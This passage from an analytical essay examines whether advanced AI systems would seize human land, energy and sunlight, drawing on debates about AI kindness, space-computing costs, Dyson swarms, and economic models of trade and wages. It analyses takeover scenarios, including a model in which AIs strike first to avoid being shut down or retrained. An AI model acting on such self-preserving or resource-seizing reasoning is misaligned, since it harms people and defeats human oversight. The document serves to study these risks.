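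Tarsney adds that the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Rival AI systems would be in that situation with each other. Together, though, they might come close to absolute power over humans, and an agreement to divide human property would remove much of the risk. The theorems can't be used to predict whether the AIs would reach such an agreement, because they describe an agent making choices on its own.

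A system might also hesitate to stockpile for a distant project if it expected its goals to change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, we cannot assume that an AI would seize land today for a use it might have in fifty years.

### Whether an AI might be slightly kind

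The convergence argument assumes that nothing in the AI's goals gives it a reason to spare people. Paul Christiano doubts this. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. He notes that people would readily spend more than that on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If the gain is that small, even a faint preference for sparing humans would outweigh it.

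Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to foreigners' welfare. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state can spare its neighbour's people and still take their land.

Christiano bases his case for expecting some kindness from AI systems partly on humans, the one highly intelligent species we can observe. He thinks people would give well over a millionth of their resources to help weaker creatures get what they want, even though they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. AI systems learn to imitate people, and their training rewards them for being kind or at least appearing so. He also expects their preferences to be messy, which makes kindness more likely to be among them. Yudkowsky's hundred wants can therefore support either side,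 because one might be to use every watt and another to leave people alone.

Christiano concedes that enough training could remove an AI's kindness if kindness were a real disadvantage in that training. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI after it has become clever.

Soares replies that making an AI care about people even a little is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he worries about how it would act on that. People who love nature might still redesign it to stop animals suffering, and an AI that loved humanity might replace it with an improved copy. Even granting people's wishes involves choices that could go badly. For example, a powerful AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether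 to let the baby grow up.

In the model of regions, Christiano claims that the AI gains so little from the human region that even a minute Δu would exceed that gain. Soares's claim is about which state of the region the AI would value most. The agent in the toy world that cared about the human region still filled it with 1s. Christiano has the stronger argument about how little an AI would give up by sparing people, at least once AIs have abundant resources, but this helps only if the AI wants the actual people to go on living as they choose. Neither man has evidence that would settle this, and Christiano acknowledges that an AI's faint preferences could also be hostile.

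An AI's wealth matters to both sides of the dispute. In the table's example, an insatiable system with a million units would spare people if it valued doing so at about a millionth of what it had. With only 10 units, it would have to value sparing them at about a tenth, which is more than slight kindness. A mildly kind AI in a close contest with its rivals might therefore still take people's power stations.

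Once the contest was over, a single kind system among several indifferent ones could protect people by offering each rival slightly more than the rival expected to gain from taking human property. If Christiano's estimate of the stakes is right, even a system that cared very little about people could find this trade worthwhile.

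## Engineering evidence on whether Earth or space is cheaper

An AI system that wanted more energy would presumably start with the cheapest source. Many people expect that source to be in space, where there is far more sunlight and nobody lives. Soares points out that an AI could eventually harvest both Earth and space, but this does not settle which it would harvest first, or how long people would have before it turned to the other. Engineers have begun to compare the costs because several companies now plan to run AI on satellites.

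### What data centres use today

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 1.7 percent of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' use rose 17 percent that year, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent.

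Data centres still use very little electricity compared with what empty land could supply. Desert solar panels averaging 35 watts per square metre could run all the world's data centres from about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greater London. A real solar farm would need several times that area because of the gaps between rows of panels.

The strain from data centres is mostly local. IET, the British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could together need 50 gigawatts, which is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 American states and Washington, D.C., the price paid to power plants for promising to be available rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that next year's bill to data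 centres. Local opponents also blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks such opposition.

Water is a smaller expense. Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, an early language model, took about 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling, or a little over a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool. Today's largest models need far more. But a company can cool chips with seawater or air instead if it is willing to pay.

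Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre at 35 to 60 billion dollars. Running it costs about 900 million a year, including 600 million for electricity and at most 100 million for land and taxes together. An AI system that stole all its power and land would therefore save about 700 million dollars a year on a plant that cost at least 35 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and equipment, which the system would still have to obtain.

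Theft could, however, save an AI system a lot of time. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks that delay data centres, sometimes by years. A system that wanted to expand quickly might value a working, grid-connected power station at far more than its market price, but it would have less reason to want a farm.

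### Plans for computing in orbit

A satellite can follow the line between day and night around the Earth, so its solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues calculate in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) that a panel in this orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy a year as one at a middle latitude on the ground. Their paper describes Google's Project Suncatcher, which would fly clusters of satellites carrying Google's AI chips and connect them by laser. One example cluster has 81 satellites within a kilometre of its centre. The team fired a proton beam at one of the chips, which survived more radiation than it would receive in five years in orbit. Google and the satellite company Planet Labs plan to launch two test satellites by early 2027, according to The Next Web.

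SpaceX has much larger plans. It told investors in 2026 that it would begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028 (Fortune, 2026). It aims eventually to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year. According to Eka (2026), in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, that would mean lifting about a million tonnes into orbit annually, while the whole world now launches about 3,000.

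On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million of these satellites. SpaceX must have one in orbit by November 2033, half by 2038 and all by 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). On December 1, the chip company Nvidia announced a computing platform it had designed with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

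SpaceX would also need enough rockets to use the licence. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 launches a year that SpaceX has approval or clearance to make with Starship, its new heavy rocket. Starship had reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence. If each flight carried 150 tonnes and each tonne of satellite provided 100 kilowatts, as Elon Musk hopes, 145 flights would add about 2 gigawatts a year. Data centres on the ground are on course to add about 10 gigawatts of average demand a year until 2030.

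### The price of a watt

The Suncatcher paper compares the cost of launching a solar-powered satellite with the cost of electricity on the ground. A current Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. To find the launch cost of one kilowatt for one year, multiply the launch price per kilogram by the satellite's mass, then divide by its power and its lifetime:

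$3,600 × 575 / (28 × 5) ≈ $14,800

$200 × 575 / (28 × 5) ≈ $820

The first line uses the paper's figure for the current launch price, and the second uses a price that Google thinks is plausible by about 2035. With less rounding, the launch cost alone is $14,700 per kilowatt-year at the current price and $810 at the lower one. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 for a kilowatt-year of power on the ground. Google expects launch prices to fall that far only if SpaceX flies about 180 Starships a year, which is more than its present approvals allow.

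These sums leave out the cost of building the satellite, so they make orbit look cheaper than it is. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes the cost of chips, cooling, buildings and repairs. It finds that a data centre in orbit would cost the same as one on the ground if launch cost about $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of Forethought's estimate of today's price. Forethought expects Starship to reach that price if SpaceX can fly each rocket about ten times. Cooling is affordable, because thin panels can radiate the heat into space. Broken chips are a bigger problem, since nobody can replace them, and Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose 9 percent of its computing power every year.

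Other estimates are less favourable to orbit. TechTarget reports a model by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at Varda Space Industries, in which orbit costs more than three times as much as the ground. His ground figure is lower than Forethought's for chips alone, so the two models must cover different things. The consulting firm BCG puts orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the cost of the ground today and about 1.5 times within a decade.

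| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues: 1 kilowatt of power for a year | $3,600 | $570–3,000 | $14,700 |
| Same | $200 | $570–3,000 | $810 |
| Forethought: 1 gigawatt of computing for five years | $250 | $37–43 billion | $48 billion |
| Same, with lighter equipment | $100 | $37–43 billion | $35 billion |
| Same, with much lighter equipment | $50 | $37–43 billion | $30 billion |
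| McCalip: 1 gigawatt data centre for five years | July 2026 assumptions | $15.9 billion | $51.1 billion |

Training a large model in orbit is also hard because thousands of racks of chips have to exchange results constantly, and laser links between satellites carry far less data than the cables in a building. Van Berkel estimates very roughly that training in orbit would cost more than a hundred times as much as on the ground, and thinks even ten years is optimistic for making it competitive. Answering users' questions in orbit is much easier, because a single satellite could eventually handle each request by itself.

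Part of orbit's appeal also applies only to law-abiding companies. A satellite operator avoids grid-connection queues, planning hearings and lawsuits from neighbours. An AI system prepared to ignore property rights could avoid them on the ground too, so it would have less reason than Google to pay extra for orbit. At present prices, the objection that space is an easier target fails for the next several years, and empty land is an easier target than either space or farmland.

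### How fast machines could multiply

These prices assume an economy in which people still do most of the work. Forethought says its forecast for orbital data centres leaves out AI advanced enough to transform the economy. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all the thinking and then most of the manual labour too.

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. They estimate that better direction could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to ten. In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including building more robots and factories, and with current technology they could double their numbers about once a year.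 The third stage uses nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things and could multiply faster still.

A doubling time of a year is plausible if machines can build new machines fast enough. Suppose a set of factories and robots worth 100 can produce, after repairs, new factories and robots at a rate of 70 a year. If the new ones immediately start building more, the total doubles in about a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar doubling time using standard American input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. He uses them to estimate how fast all the industries could expand together if labour were free. In an interview with Forethought, he argues that the result holds even under heavy regulation, and that shortages of raw materials would not be a hard barrier.

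Today's factories are much slower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that factories produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that production doubles every eight years. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from only about 16,000 a year. Sudden surges in demand, such as the mobilisation for the Second World War, sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases that Epoch AI considers most comparable. Its estimates assume human managers and workers, so they don't contradict Davidson and Hadshar, but they mean that a one-year doubling time depends on automation that nobody has yet demonstrated, in mines and foundries as well as robot factories.

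The next table starts from the 55 gigawatts that data centres used in 2025 and counts the doublings needed to reach larger sources of power. If the doubling time did fall to a year, the number of doublings would also be roughly the number of years. The solar figures are based on the assumption that panels capture a tenth of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere.

| Power supply | Terawatts | Doublings |
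|---|---|---|
| All the energy people use now | 19 | 8.4 |
| Panels on all barren land | 700 | 13.6 |
| Panels on all barren land and farmland | 2,300 | 15.3 |
| Panels on all barren land and ocean | 13,000 | 17.9 |
| The whole Sun | 383 trillion | 52.6 |

Panels on every desert would thus allow the machines almost fourteen doublings. Adding all the world's farmland would allow fewer than two more. The ocean would allow more than four, but salt, storms and deep water would make floating panels expensive, so a system might well prefer farmland.

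### Heat and pollution

A machine economy that never touched anyone's land could still make the planet too hot for people. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, having reflected the other 30 percent, and it radiates the same amount at an average temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. (The ground is warmer because the atmosphere traps heat.) Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if machines add *Q* terawatts of heat, the new radiating temperature is

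T = 255 × (1 + Q / 122,000)^¼

Adding 1 percent, or 1,220 terawatts, raises the temperature by about 0.6 °C, and adding 10 percent raises it by about 6 °C. The ground would probably warm two or three times as much, because warmer air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. Humanity's present energy use would reach the 1 percent level after six doublings and the 10 percent level after a little more than nine.

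The limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the planet, such as power from nuclear fusion, fossil fuels or satellites that beam electricity to the ground. Solar panels mostly catch sunlight that would have turned into heat anyway, but they are darker than sand. If desert ground reflects a third of the sunlight and panels a tenth, covering all barren land would add about 800 terawatts of heat and warm the planet by roughly 0.4 °C before counting the same feedbacks. The ocean is already dark, so panels there would add very little heat.

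Chips and motors could keep working on a planet several degrees warmer, though they would need more cooling. Harvests would fail long before the machines did. An AI system that ignored people would therefore have little reason of its own to limit warming to a level that was safe for them. It would eventually have a reason to move its computers into space, where they can radiate heat directly, but the move might come too late for agriculture.

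The move would also cause pollution. Satellites in low orbits last about five years and then burn up, leaving fine particles of aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation by American government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up each year. In the simulation, the particles changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by as much as 1.5 °C and affected the ozone hole. If SpaceX launched a million tonnes a year, about a hundred times as much would eventually come down each year. Canales notes that the FCC declined to carry out an environmental review before granting the licence.

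### Dismantling Mercury

Launching material from Earth is an expensive way to build in space. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury instead. Mercury has plenty of metal, weak gravity and no atmosphere, and sunlight there is more than six times as strong as at Earth.

Robots would land on Mercury with some solar collectors and start mining. They would turn the ore into thin mirrors and launch them into orbit around the Sun with electromagnetic tracks. The mirrors would focus sunlight on power stations, which would send energy back to the mines so that the robots could dig faster and launch more mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured light becomes usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material. They also assume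 that half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors and that turning ore into a working collector in orbit takes five years.

A solar collector made from Mercury's rock would take 2.7 days to supply the energy needed to lift its own material. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, comes to about 3.9 kilograms per square metre. A square metre of collector needs 7.8 kilograms of rock, because half is waste, and lifting each kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the total is 71 megajoules. The same square metre receives about 9,100 watts of sunlight and contributes a thirtieth of it, 303 watts, to lifting.

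The five years of processing limit the project's speed. In that time, each collector could provide the energy to lift about 670 more. If the project began with one square kilometre of collectors and grew 670-fold every five years, it would surround the Sun in six cycles, or about 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate 31 years, with most of the mass leaving the planet in the last four. If processing took one year, the same arithmetic would give about eight years.

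Their timetable seems to ignore how much the work would heat Mercury. Lifting nearly the whole planet in four years would take about 10²² watts on average. If 1 percent of that energy warmed the surface, the surface would reach around 2,000 °C, hot enough to melt rock and any robots on it. The last stage would probably have to go more slowly, or the robots would have to break the planet into pieces and spread them out first. The earlier stages don't have this problem. After only two cycles, or ten years, the collectors would supply about 1,400 terawatts, twice as much as solar panels covering all of Earth's barren land.

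### The cost of sparing Earth's sunlight

A finished swarm at Mercury's distance would leave Earth in the dark unless its builders arranged for sunlight to reach it. Even a partly built swarm that blocked a tenth of the Sun's light evenly in all directions would cool Earth by more than 6 °C before climate feedbacks, making it about as cold as it was in the last ice age.

Earth receives only 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, a share Yudkowsky compares to 77 dollars of Bernard Arnault's fortune. But a real swarm would have to give up much more light than that to keep Earth lit. A collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun in 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so a hole in the swarm would not stay lined up with Earth. A permanent opening would have to be a ring all the way around the Sun in the plane of Earth's orbit.

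Suppose first that the Sun were a point of light. The ring would then need to be only as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, about 0.005 degrees, and its share of the sphere would be Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun:

6,378 / 149,600,000 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

This agrees with the usual estimate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 90,000 times Earth's share of sunlight. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and sunlight reaches us from its whole disc. If sunlight could reach us only through a ring that narrow, people would see a thin bright line across a dark Sun and get less than 1 percent of their present light.

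To keep the whole disc visible, the opening at Mercury's distance has to be nearly as wide as the Sun. The paths of light narrow steadily from the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres to Earth's radius of 6,378, and Mercury's orbit is 38.7 percent of the way along. The opening's radius is therefore

0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,378 ≈ 429,000 km

Dividing this by the 57.9 million kilometres between Mercury and the Sun gives the ring's share of the sphere, 0.74 percent.

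| What the swarm gives up | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of Arnault's $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A moving window that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A permanent ring, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| A permanent ring, with the real Sun | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | $1.3 billion |

An empty ring would also be hard to maintain. Every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so orbiting collectors would keep passing through the gap, and collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre are far too heavy to hover on the pressure of sunlight. The moving window is more practical. A collector in Earth's orbital plane would pass between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days and could turn edge-on for the roughly six and a half hours each pass takes. The swarm would lose about 14 millionths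 of its light this way. It might lose only a few billionths if it captured all the sunlight and lit Earth with narrow beams of artificial light, but people would then depend on somebody maintaining the lamps.

These sacrifices are all small, and an AI that cared even modestly about people would make them. In Yudkowsky's version, it would have been enough for the AI to be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people, but a window in the swarm would take more than that. The AI would also have to keep clearing away broken collectors that drifted across the window for as long as people needed sunlight.

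### Which resources come first

In the early years, the cheapest option for an AI system would be to use existing chips, grids and power stations. It could pay for them, as AI companies do now, and would gain little from stealing land or electricity unless it were short of time. It would next turn to new sites. The best of these are often occupied, because a field near a power line and a good road is cheaper to build on than remote desert. A growing AI economy would therefore want small amounts of occupied land from the beginning, and could usually buy or rent it.

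It would need human land on a large scale only when the good desert sites ran out. Starting from today's data centres, that would take almost fourteen years with a doubling time of one year, and more than a century with the eight-year doubling time of robotic arms. Launching rockets from Earth could not delay this for long. To double again after filling the deserts, the economy would need another 700 terawatts within a year. Even at Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne, supplying that from space would take 7 billion tonnes of satellites, or about 130,000 Starship flights a day.

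Space could absorb that much growth only if factories there were already making collectors from local material. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a project that reached Mercury in the fourth year of the boom would supply more power than all the deserts by the fourteenth year, about when the deserts filled up. If the project started ten years later, or each cycle took ten years instead of five, farmland would be the next cheapest large site on Earth for several years.

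Even then, panels on all the world's farmland would support less than two years of further growth. The system would have to weigh that growth against the resources needed to seize the land and the loss of any trade with the people who depended on it for food.

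## Economic models of humans as trading partners

An AI system that seized people's farmland would lose whatever trade it had with them, which is the loss T in the condition for taking. Some writers expect this loss to stay large even after machines outperform people at every job, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

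### Hot dogs and buns

In his MIRI essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but it still saves an hour by giving Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. In the time it takes to make one of its own hot dogs, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make one of its own. Both countries therefore gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

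The example compares trading with leaving each other alone, but Freedonia might also be able to invade. Suppose Sylvania's land would make Freedonia's workers 10 percent more productive. They would then need only 23.6 hours, which saves 2.4 hours instead of the 1 hour they save by trading. If fighting for the land and guarding it took 2 hours, the net saving would be only 0.4 hours, and trade would be the better choice.

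Sylvania could also offer better terms. If it accepted 24 buns for its 15 hot dogs, Freedonia would work 23.4 hours, less than it would after even an effortless invasion, and Sylvania would work 49, still an hour less than it would alone. But Sylvania can save Freedonia at most 4 hours without working longer than it would alone, by giving 20 hot dogs for 30 buns. If invading for Sylvania's land would save Freedonia a net 6 hours, ordinary trade would not protect Sylvania.

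### What it costs to keep a person alive

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Workers need land, energy and materials to stay alive, and a stronger party may have a better use for those. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, and they presumably had a comparative advantage in some jobs. But their work was often worth less than their hay, and that advantage did not save them from slaughter.

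Let *m* be what a person's work is worth to an AI system in a year, after any pay beyond their upkeep. It cannot be more than the AI would spend to get the same work done another way. Let *u* be the value of what the AI could make with the person's upkeep, and *k* the yearly cost of taking it. Trade beats taking when

m > u − k

Suppose *m* is 10, *u* is 6 and *k* is 1. Trade is worth 10 to the AI and taking is worth 5, so it trades. Then someone builds a robot that does the same job for 3, and a shortage of land raises *u* to 8. Trade is now worth at most 3 and taking is worth 7. The person works as well as before, and may still have a comparative advantage in the job, but the AI now gains more by taking than by trading.

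We can roughly compare the value of a person's land and labor to an AI in units of energy. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person. Solar panels on that much land would produce about 200 kilowatts, by the estimate given earlier, while a human body runs on only 100 watts. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Today's AI chips perform very roughly 10¹⁵ per kilowatt, so a machine matching a brain's computation would use between 10 and 1,000 kilowatts. Someone who works 40 hours a week would therefore save the AI between 2.4 and 240 kilowatts on average. Over most of that range, the AI would get more energy by covering the person's farmland with panels than it would save through the person's work.

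Salib and Goldstein argue that the value of human labour to an AI depends on which resource limits the AI. People need energy to live, so an AI that was short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But an AI may instead be short of AI chips, which people do not need to live. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and never has enough chips. Even if its robots were better than people at maintaining its servers, controlling the robots would take up chips it could use to find primes, so it would do better to hire people and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas.

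At present chips are expensive and deserts are empty, so this argument has some force. It would lose that force once AI systems could build their own chip factories and had filled the good desert sites. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might develop fusion power and so end the energy shortage. But the waste heat from generating that much fusion power on Earth could make the planet too hot for people.

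Keeping people alive could also take far fewer resources. If machines could turn electricity into food with 10 percent efficiency, a person would need 1 kilowatt of power instead of 0.6 hectares of farmland. AI systems would then have little reason to let useful workers starve, but no reason to leave them their farmland. An AI strong enough to dictate terms could take everything people own beyond what they need to survive and still have their labour.

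### Contracts with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein use a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs to show how trade could prevent a war. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it pursues its own goals, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. In the game, each player can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff.

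| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring humans in return. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects assumptions that Salib and Goldstein defend: a successful attacker takes what the loser held, fighting destroys some of it, and it is better to attack than to defend.

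Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be shut down might not help either. Humans would have to leave an obedient AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. They can do this if there is 5,000 to share after a one-sided attack, but not if there is 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine in return for computing time and sue if the buyer refused to provide the time. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the courts, but courts can enforce small bargains. In the model, each completed bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a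 surprise attack.

Peace is still not certain at that point, because a player who trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Suppose trade will bring each side a total of X if neither attacks, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability *p*. It should trade only if

p · X > 5,000 · p + 1,000 · (1 − p)

With X at 5,001, each side needs to be 99.9 percent sure of the other. After 2,000 bargains, X is 6,000 and each side needs to be only 50 percent sure. After 5,000 bargains, 10 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise the need for trust, and recommend granting AIs the rights early, while they are still weak, to show that humans mean to keep the peace.

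But they dismiss impatience too quickly. They write that players who valued later bargains less would generally just need more of them. But if each bargain is worth even 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total can never exceed 5,000. With one bargain a day, a player who discounts the future by more than about 20 percent a year will therefore always prefer to attack. AIs whose economy doubled every year would discount the future by half, because a machine seized today would become two by next year. Daily bargains worth 3 each would then total only about 1,600, unless they grew along with the economy.

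The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned by trading. A real AI would presumably keep its earnings, so it would compare what it would gain by attacking with the value of the remaining trade. It would have a reason to attack once the remaining trade was worth less than 5,000, which would happen before human labour became useless. If humans could foresee that moment, they would have a reason to attack before it arrived. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the cooperative result requires a game with no fixed end.

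They expect peace to hold only with AIs of moderate power, which humans cannot easily control but which would still suffer losses in a war. Human labour must also remain worth buying. To prolong these conditions, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without oversight. They also suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. This would raise C, the cost of seizing, and would protect people even if their labour were worthless, as long as AIs still needed the chip factories.

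### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that powerful AIs would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) replies that this is not because ants are weak. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops or leave our kitchens, and we cannot get most of those services by force.

She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 in sugar, and guesses that they would work for $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could clear 70 grams of crumbs a day, which she thinks is more than a small cafeteria drops. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We don't hire the ants because we can't tell them what we want, and they may not have the memory to keep a bargain. AI systems can talk to us, so a communication barrier would not prevent them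 from trading with humans.

Grace's argument about ants is persuasive, but it depends on their low upkeep and on there being no cheaper cleaner. If someone built a robot that cleaned the cafeteria for $2 a day, even talking ants would lose the job, because nobody would pay them the $3 they need for food. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, but she thinks this may not happen as soon as they become very powerful, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

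Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. Grace says that if ants understood a warning, we could give them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, which would save us the trouble of killing them. AI systems might likewise pay people to leave land the systems wanted. But they would not pay more than it would cost to remove the people by force, and robots might make that very cheap.

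### Wages after full automation

Several economists have modelled wages in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do all the work people do. A wage is roughly what one more worker adds to production, so it is useful evidence of how much AI systems would value human labour. However, an employer who pays a high wage does not necessarily gain much from the worker.

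In Restrepo's model, a machine can do any job if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

Restrepo shows that AIs would eventually work in every bottleneck job, although comparative advantage might lead us to expect them to specialise in some and leave the rest to people. The AIs' part of the economy would keep growing while the human part stood still, until it became profitable to use computers for the human jobs as well. A worker's wage could then never exceed the price of the computing power needed to replace them. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates would earn less than that, since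 otherwise machines would take over those jobs too.

Restrepo still expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but he expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. Eight billion brains each performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would together perform 8 × 10²⁷. He cites an estimate that computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, in which case people would contribute about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

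The high wages would give people little protection. If an AI pays workers exactly what machines would cost, it gains nothing by employing them, because if they all disappeared, it could spend their wages on machines that did the same work. T would then be close to zero, apart from any supplementary work that the AIs wanted.

*We Won't be Missed* has no fixed supply of land. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a fixed stock of minerals or other matter, and finds that wages then start to fall at a lower level of automation. They end up equal to the return on capital, so a person earns no more than a machine. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how a fixed resource could make wages too low to live on. In his model, output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

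Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

AI workers count as labour. In a competitive market the wage is *a*·Y/L and the rent on a unit of land is *c*·Y/W. Dividing the wage by the rent gives the amount of land that a worker can afford:

(a / c) · (W / L)

Technology and capital have cancelled out, so if AIs make the labour force 1,000 times larger, a wage will rent only a thousandth as much land, however much technology improves. Someone who could once afford 100 times the land needed to feed them could then afford only a tenth of the land they need. More productive farms would help by reducing the land each person needed. Without them, a landowner would earn more by renting the fields to machines than by feeding the worker and keeping everything the worker produced; that is, *u* would be greater than *m*.

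Barnett thinks AIs would speed up innovation, so wages may well rise for many years before they fall. He doubts innovation can offset the shortage of land forever, since productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output by 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

The economist Seth Benzell is more hopeful, giving a 71 percent chance in his podcast episode with Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. One reason is that people may keep paying each other for work they prefer humans to do, such as performing weddings and other rituals. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, also mentions that this "relational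 sector" might stay scarce. Such work could give people a good living, but an AI that did not care who performed a wedding would lose nothing if weddings stopped. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for its own sake.

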